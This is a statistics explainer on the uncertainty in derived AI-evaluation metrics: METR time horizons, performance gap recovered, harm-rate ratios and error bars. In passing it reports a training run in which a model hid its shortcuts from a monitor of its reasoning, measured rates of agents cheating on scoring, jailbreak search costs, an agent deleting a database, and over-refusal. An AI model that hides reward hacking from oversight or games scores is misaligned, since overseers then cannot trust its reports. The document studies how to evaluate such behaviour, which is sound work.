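METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, usually the geometric mean of several successful attempts. Each AI model tries each task several times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, fits a logistic regression to the successes and failures. In slightly different notation from METR's, the fitted curve is

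log-odds of success = a + b × log₂(t),

where t is the task's length in minutes. The slope b is negative because longer tasks are harder. The 50% time horizon is the length at which success and failure are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for t gives

log₂(horizon) = −a/b, so horizon = 2^(−a/b).

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success equal ln 4, or about 1.39. According to METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply an intercept of about 3.9 and a slope of about −0.41, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.41.

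A 12-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI model works. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

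### Why the intervals are lopsided

The delta method shows how the slope affects precision. If L is the log horizon, −a/b, its derivatives with respect to a and b are −1/b and −L/b. Combining the two errors gives

standard error of L ≈ (standard error of a + bL) / |b|,

where the numerator is the uncertainty in the fitted log-odds at the horizon, with L held fixed. With a slope of −0.41, an error of 0.5 in those log-odds moves the horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a slope of −0.8, the same error moves it by a factor of 1.5.

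Converting the interval from logarithms to hours makes it lopsided, because one doubling either side of 12 hours gives 6 and 24 hours. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided even in doublings, extending 1.2 below the estimate and 2.5 above it. Error in the slope can explain this remaining asymmetry. The table keeps the 80% horizon at 70 minutes and changes only the slope.

| Fall in log-odds per doubling of task length | 50% horizon |
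|---|---|
| 0.61 | 5.6 hours |
| 0.51 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.41 | 12 hours |
| 0.31 | 26 hours |
| 0.21 | 113 hours |

The same change in the slope shifts the time horizon much more when the slope is close to zero. If success did not depend on task length, the slope would be zero and the curve would never cross 50%.

To estimate where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI model often fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. When a model solves nearly every task, short tasks determine most of the curve, and the horizon is an extrapolation from them.

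In May 2026, METR added the last horizon to its original chart, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

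Including longer tasks helps narrow the confidence interval around a model's time horizon. When METR (2026) added more of them in January, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. However, only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged suite had measured human times, and the times for the rest were estimated.

### How METR computes the intervals, and what they omit

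METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve every time. Resampling whole families matters because repeated attempts add little information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that all of an AI model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and the fitted curve were right, the figure would be about 60%.

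The bootstrap accounts for the choice of tasks, but it assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape and that the task lengths are correct. METR's research note of March 2026 tests both assumptions. It also describes a mistake that METR had just corrected, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

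A few failures on easy tasks can also flatten the curve. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it can fit unexpected failures there only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

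METR therefore tried other curves, including one with the same slope for every AI model. That version best predicted results on held-out task families, and it implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Sharing the slope is a sensible remedy for an unstable denominator, because the slope is then estimated from all the AI models' data.

Errors in task length also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. To estimate the effect of these errors, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The results suggested that correcting for the noise could lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

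*How to game the METR plot* criticises the small number of tasks behind the 2025 results and gives an example of a poor fit. METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the model succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved no tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

METR replies to such statistical concerns that reasonable alternative fits mostly lower recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, but leave them inside the published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. This defence is fair for recent AI models, whose intervals are very wide, but less so for some older ones. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI models with a flexible curve instead of the straight line, and some of their estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's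 95% intervals. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than a straight line with a shared slope.

Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Calculating a time horizon means converting difficulty back into human time, so where difficulty hardly changes with task length, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

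Other objections concern what the tasks represent. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are unrealistic and that the people who supplied the human times are a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. A confidence interval for the horizon on METR's tasks can't show how well those tasks represent other work. A January 2026 METR note by Thomas Kwa discusses the metric's limitations and common misinterpretations.

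### Doubling times

Estimating a doubling time requires a second regression. The analyst fits a straight line to the log₂ horizons of many AI models against their release dates. The slope is the number of doublings per year, and the reciprocal of the slope is the doubling time in years.

Chance errors in AI models' results are independent across models, so they tend to average out along the trend line. Errors in the human times affect every AI model's horizon and do not average out, but they may cancel out of the doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 2 hours to 8 in a year, doubling every six months. If every human time is double the true value, the horizon actually rose from 1 hour to 4, and the doubling time is still six months. If only the longer tasks' times are double the true value, the horizon actually rose from 2 hours to 4, and the doubling time is a year.

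ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern in METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But the data could not rule out that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and METR's doubling time would be too long.

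METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model, although the models face the same tasks. Overlapping intervals therefore do not show that two models' horizons are indistinguishable. A better comparison would apply the same resampled tasks to both models and compute the ratio of their horizons for each resample.

Horizons at the bottom of the scale can also distort the trend. *Think Fast* (2026) studies AI models that answer without written reasoning and estimates a doubling time of 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691. That estimate excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored near chance on the paper's tasks. Including them requires choosing a minimum horizon, and the doubling time changes steadily with that choice.

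### Performance gap recovered

Some safety researchers study whether a strong AI model can learn well from a weaker one's flawed labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) credits the usual metric, performance gap recovered, to a 2024 paper by Burns and colleagues. The formula is

(achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the weak supervisor's score, "achieved" is the strong model's score after training on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. The result is 0 if the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

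Suppose the three scores are 60%, 62% and 64%, each with an independent standard error of 1 point. A standard error that small takes about 2,400 test questions per score. The strong model has recovered 2 of the 4 points, or 50% of the gap. The numerator and the denominator each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because both contain the weak score. The delta-method variance is

(2 + 0.5² × 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 1) / 4² = 0.094,

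which gives a standard error of 0.31 and a 95% interval of −0.10 to 1.10. Fieller's method, with the covariance included, gives −0.33 to 1.33. The experiment is therefore compatible with recovering the whole gap, recovering none of it, or doing worse than the supervisor.

Overestimating the ceiling changes the result by a different amount than underestimating it by the same margin. A ceiling of 64% gives 0.50, while 63% would give 0.67 and 65% would give 0.40. Errors in the weak score have the opposite asymmetry, so the interval is symmetric when the achieved score is exactly halfway between the weak score and the ceiling. With an achieved score of 63%, the estimate would be 0.75 and Fieller's interval would run from 0.08 to 1.88, extending much further above the estimate than below it.

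A wider gap between the weak score and the ceiling solves most of the problem. The next table varies this gap while keeping the achieved score halfway between the two and every standard error at 1 point.

| Weak, achieved and ceiling scores | Denominator's distance from zero, in standard errors | Delta-method interval | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 61, 62 | 1.4 | −0.70 to 1.70 | Every possible value |
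| 60, 62, 64 | 2.8 | −0.10 to 1.10 | −0.33 to 1.33 |
| 60, 65, 70 | 7.1 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 60, 70, 80 | 14.1 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports the average performance gap recovered over many tasks and includes a task only if the strong model outscores the weak one by at least 4 standard errors. This filter keeps the denominators away from zero, but the interval for a single task can still be wide. If a task only just passes, its three scores are equally precise, and the achieved score is halfway between the weak and strong scores, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99. Averaging over many tasks reduces that uncertainty. The filter also changes the estimand, because the average excludes tasks on which the two models score similarly.

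### Other normalised gaps

The judge-corrected harm rate has the same form, with the judge's false positive rate as the floor and its true positive rate as the ceiling. So does Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The denominator of Cohen's kappa, one minus chance agreement, is small when harm is rare, because two judges who flag very few answers will agree on most answers by chance. Suppose each judge flags 12 of 400 answers, and 6 of these are the same. They agree on 97% of answers, chance agreement is 94.2%, and kappa is 0.48. If they had flagged 8 of the same answers, kappa would be 0.66, and with 4 it would be 0.31.

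### How far the denominator is from zero

Dividing the denominator by its standard error is a check that works for all these metrics. If the result is below 1.96, the data put no useful limits on the ratio. In the table above, delta-method intervals are adequate when the denominator is about 7 standard errors but too narrow when it is about 3, where Fieller's method or a bootstrap is safer. With scores of 60%, 62% and 64%, a denominator of 7 standard errors would require about 15,000 questions per score.

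The denominator of a time horizon is the slope. If the 80% horizon is again held at 70 minutes, METR's limits of 5.3 and 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to slopes of about −0.63 and −0.24. These suggest a standard error of roughly 0.1, which puts the slope about 4 standard errors from zero. An evaluator should also check that the horizon lies within the range of task lengths tested, because even a precisely estimated slope is a poor guide to tasks much longer than any in the suite.

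## Reading and reporting derived metrics in safety reports

If a model's harmful answers fall from 12 to 6 in 400, its developer can report 50% less harm or 1.5% more safe answers. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only either figure cannot tell that the counts are compatible with no improvement in the underlying rate.

### One pair of counts, several headlines

| Headline | Calculation | 95% interval |
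|---|---|---|
| Half as many harmful answers | 1.5% / 3% | 0.19 to 1.32 times as many |
| Old model twice as harmful | 3% / 1.5% | 0.76 to 5.3 times |
| Harm down by 1.5 percentage points | 1.5% − 3% | 3.8 points lower to 0.7 higher |
| 1.5% more safe answers | 98.5% / 97% | 0.6% fewer to 3.7% more |
| Odds of harm down 51% | (6/394) / (12/388) | 82% lower to 33% higher |

The first and fourth headlines both describe a change of 1.5 percentage points, one relative to the old model's 3% of harmful answers and the other relative to its 97% of safe ones. Repeated attempts give another figure. If each attempt independently had the same chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts would fall from 95% to 78%, a relative reduction of only 18%.

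*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail, typically without confidence intervals. The paper recommends calling this share an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of a probability, because it measures resistance to particular prompts rather than safety in general. The paper also warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

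### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

The difference between two harm rates is the natural scale for estimating how much harm a change prevents. If users send a million prompts like those in the test, a fall from 3% to 1.5% means about 15,000 fewer harmful answers. This estimate may not apply to ordinary use, because evaluators often choose prompts likely to provoke bad behaviour. If the harm rate in ordinary use is 0.1%, no improvement can lower it by 1.5 percentage points.

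A ratio is more likely than an absolute difference to carry over from a test to ordinary use. A filter that blocks half of all harmful answers, whatever the prompt, halves the harm rate in both settings. But real filters may be less consistent. One that stops most crude requests and few disguised ones would reduce harm by a much larger percentage in ordinary use than in a jailbreak test. A ratio also doesn't measure the amount of harm, since falls from 30% to 15% and from 0.002% to 0.001% are both 50% reductions.

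Odds ratios are symmetrical and convenient for regression, but readers easily mistake them for risk ratios, and their values depend on which variables the analyst adjusts for. An evaluator should therefore convert them back to harm rates before publishing.

No one scale suits every purpose, so a report should start with the two harm rates. Readers can calculate the other measures from these rates, but cannot recover the rates from a ratio.

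Some safety questions don't need a ratio. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, discuss searching an agent's logs for cases where it deleted a database. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to establish the danger. Such events are rare enough for people to check each suspected case, so the search should be designed mainly to avoid missing any. They also point out that a coding agent can fail through a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of a project. A pass-or-fail rate counts each of these as one failure, so any ratio computed from it also ignores the difference in severity.

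### Google's training run

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the figure for shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall depends on the denominator of the last two percentages. If they are shares of all shortcuts, and the number of test runs stayed the same, the total fell by 46% while the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose by 77%. If they are shares of all test runs, unmentioned shortcuts rose by 25.2 percentage points. In that case, the total fell only if the model originally discussed shortcuts openly in more than 41% of runs.

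The rise from 11.2% to 36.4% is a ratio of 3.25. With 100 independent observations behind each percentage, the ratio's 95% interval would be 1.8 to 6.0, and with 1,000 it would be 2.7 to 3.9. Neither interval includes variation between training runs, because there was only one run. The same mistake could have a larger or smaller effect on another model, and more tests of this model would not show how much the effect varies.

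The best-supported claim is that unmentioned shortcuts became more common in this run, which is true with either denominator. Writing "Shortcuts fell by 61%" would be misleading because it leaves out the kind that increased.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published tests of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

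These reports give no counts, but the percentages limit how many runs there could have been. If every scenario had the same number of runs, each had at least 27, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to the reported 4.1%. With 30 runs per scenario, or 750 in all, Claude Fable 5.2 would have cheated 31 times and GPT-6.2 Astra 6 times. The ratio would be 5.2, with an interval of 2.2 to 12 if all the runs were independent.

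But runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached its 0.8% rate across 25 scenarios by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. Claude Fable 5.2 could have reached 4.1% by always cheating on one scenario and almost never elsewhere. The fivefold gap might come from a single scenario, and a different set of 25 could reverse the order. If a model cheats on one of 25 scenarios, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of scenarios on which it cheats is 0.1% to 20%.

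The gap between these two models and Grok 4.7 is much better supported. Even if each scenario counted as only one trial, the interval for Grok's rate would be about 33% to 69%. It is reasonable to write that Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 4%. "GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest observed rate" is also accurate, but the evidence does not support "Astra is five times as honest as Fable".

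The absolute rates matter more than the ratios to users of these agents. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If the scenarios resemble real work, 100 opportunities a day would lead to about one dishonest action by GPT-6.2 Astra, four by Claude Fable 5.2 and 51 by Grok 4.7 at the published rates.

### A hundredfold gap in cost

A ratio of jailbreak costs can hide the fact that a search found no jailbreak on one of the models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI says puts the cost above $14,200.

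If $14,200 is the amount spent on the unsuccessful search, the true average cost could be lower. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find on average and successes occur independently, a search with that budget would still find nothing 37% of the time. By the rule of three, the data support an average cost of at least $14,200/3, or about $4,700. This lower bound is about 80 times the cost for Grok and 17 times the cost for Gemini.

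FAR.AI's headline therefore only slightly overstates the gap with Grok, the weakest of the four models. Gemini's safeguards also failed often, but the gap with Gemini is well under a hundredfold.

### Refusal rates in system cards

In OpenAI's hacking tests, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the share of requests not refused fell by 79%. The interval for that reduction would be 66% to 87% with 200 prompts per model, and 74% to 83% with 1,000. Either would be strong evidence of improvement on requests of this kind. It would still be wrong to call Astra "79% less harmful", because an answer that is not a refusal may be useless to an attacker. The best way to report the result is to give the two refusal rates.

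A ratio can make a small increase in over-refusal look large. If a safeguard raised the over-refusal rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, the model would refuse harmless requests twice as often, but it would refuse only two more per thousand. Readers need both rates to weigh the extra refusals against the safeguard's benefit.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Google's 217-page safety report for that model and complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant. He notes that hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) fell by more than two thirds. That could be a fall from 30% to under 10%, or from 0.3% to under 0.1%, and only the first would greatly change how much a user should trust the model.

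### Equal ratios, unequal risk

The same percentage reduction prevents more harm where dangerous requests are common. Yu and colleagues propose weighting each category's results by its prevalence, the share of real requests that fall into it:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table uses their rates to show what would happen if a safeguard halved the number of requests not refused in every category.

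| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Not refused, per million | Prevented by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 | 34 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 | 766 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 | 4,507 |

The risk ratio is 0.5 in every row, but the safeguard stops about 800 times as many answers about sexual content as about self-harm.

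The last two rows differ from the published results, which are equivalent to about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. Those results follow from the paper's inputs only if the two prevalences are swapped, so either the printed prevalences or the published results are wrong. The two categories' refusal rates are only 4 points apart, but their exposures differ by a factor of 6 with the printed prevalences and 10 with the swapped ones.

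Yu and colleagues emphasise that similar refusal rates can hide large differences in exposure. Prevalence explains only part of this. Refusal rates of 95.1% and 80.6% leave 4.9% and 19.4% of requests unrefused, a fourfold difference before any weighting.

Weighting can also reverse an overall conclusion. Suppose a new model halves the unrefused requests in the first three categories but raises them by 10% for sexual content. Three of the four ratios improve greatly, yet the total rises slightly, from 10,627 to about 10,720 per million.

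The weighted figures are rough estimates of exposure. The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may be more extreme. Prevalence also varies between services, and an attacker can choose the requests that work best. The formula also leaves out severity, so it counts an explicit story and instructions for an attack equally. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

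### When the headline is the best of many

The largest of many estimated reductions in harm is usually an exaggeration, because random error probably helped make it the largest. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an old one in 20 categories, using 400 prompts per model in each, and both models have a true harm rate of 3% in every category. The standard error of each log ratio is 0.40, and the lowest of 20 such estimates is typically about 1.9 standard errors below zero. The category with the largest estimated reduction will therefore typically show a drop of about 50% by chance alone.

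Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this search. If each interval has exactly 95% coverage and the categories are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 excludes a ratio of 1. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which here means using 99.75% intervals. If the running example were the best of 20 comparisons, its interval would widen from 0.19–1.32 to 0.11–2.2.

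Choosing the comparison model after seeing the results has a similar effect. Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching between two earlier models in its report, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Gemini 4 Argon always wins. He considers the results on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) the clearest case. If three models are equally good and their errors are independent, the new one beats a fixed predecessor on half of the tests, but it beats at least one of two predecessors on two thirds.

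Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for a related problem, in which developers try many prompts or program settings on a benchmark and report the highest score. This is an example of the winner's curse, the tendency of a selected winner's score to overstate its true performance. Their method, SIREN, works as follows:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of candidates.
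2. Take benchmark items that the search did not use and split them into two parts.
3. Use the first part to give each candidate a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score the weighted candidates on the second part.
5. Repeat with many different splits and average the results.

A bootstrap over the benchmark items then gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from choosing between candidates. The proof covers selection rules that change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer requires an extra condition, because a tiny change in the scores can change the winner. In tests on eleven open-weight models, the correction sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

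SIREN deals with benchmark scores, but separating selection from measurement also works for safety ratios. An evaluator can use half of the prompts to find the category with the largest reduction, then report that category's ratio from the other half. In the example with 20 categories and no real change, the chosen category would show a reduction of roughly two thirds in the first half and, on average, close to none in the second. The interval is wider because the reported ratio uses only half of the harmful answers.

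### Error bars

Many charts of evaluation results make differences look more certain than they are. Arawjo observes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies plot error bars at all, the bars usually extend one standard error either side of the estimate. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does. In his opening example, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner with one-standard-error bars, but the 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide, overlap.

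The running example has the same problem. Error bars of one standard error run from 2.15% to 3.85% for the old model and from 0.89% to 2.11% for the new one. The bars do not overlap, yet the difference is only 1.4 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.15).

Error bars that show 95% intervals can make a statistically significant difference look insignificant. Arawjo notes that two bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so a difference can be significant even when the bars overlap slightly. A chart that compares two models should therefore also give the interval for their difference or ratio.

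Unlabelled error bars are even harder to interpret. In a note quoted by Arawjo, Anthropic attributes its error bars to "bootstrap sampling within problems" without specifying whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the method resamples only the answers to each problem, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably with shading that fades towards the 99% and 99.9% limits so that readers do not treat the end of a bar as a sharp boundary.

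### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to check a derived metric:

1. **Counts.** Give the number of harmful answers and the number of prompts for each model. If there are several answers per prompt or several categories, give the counts for each.
2. **Absolute rates.** Put both harm rates next to any ratio or percentage reduction, and describe the prompts they come from.
3. **Judge error rates.** State how often the judge is wrong on each model's outputs, or how many flagged answers people checked and confirmed.
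4. **Pairing.** Say whether the models answered the same prompts. If they did, give the number on which both failed.
5. **Interval.** Give a 95% interval for the derived metric itself and name the method.
6. **Advance choice.** Say whether the evaluator chose the metric, comparison model and category before seeing the results. If not, say how many comparisons there were.

For the running example, a report could meet all six requirements in a short paragraph:

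"The judge flagged 12 of 400 answers from the old model (3.0%) and 6 of 400 from the new one (1.5%), on separate random samples of prompts. People confirmed all 18 flagged answers as harmful but did not check the other 782. The risk ratio, which we chose as our main result before testing, is 0.50 (95% Koopman interval 0.20 to 1.27). The new model had a lower observed harm rate, but this test does not establish that it is less harmful."
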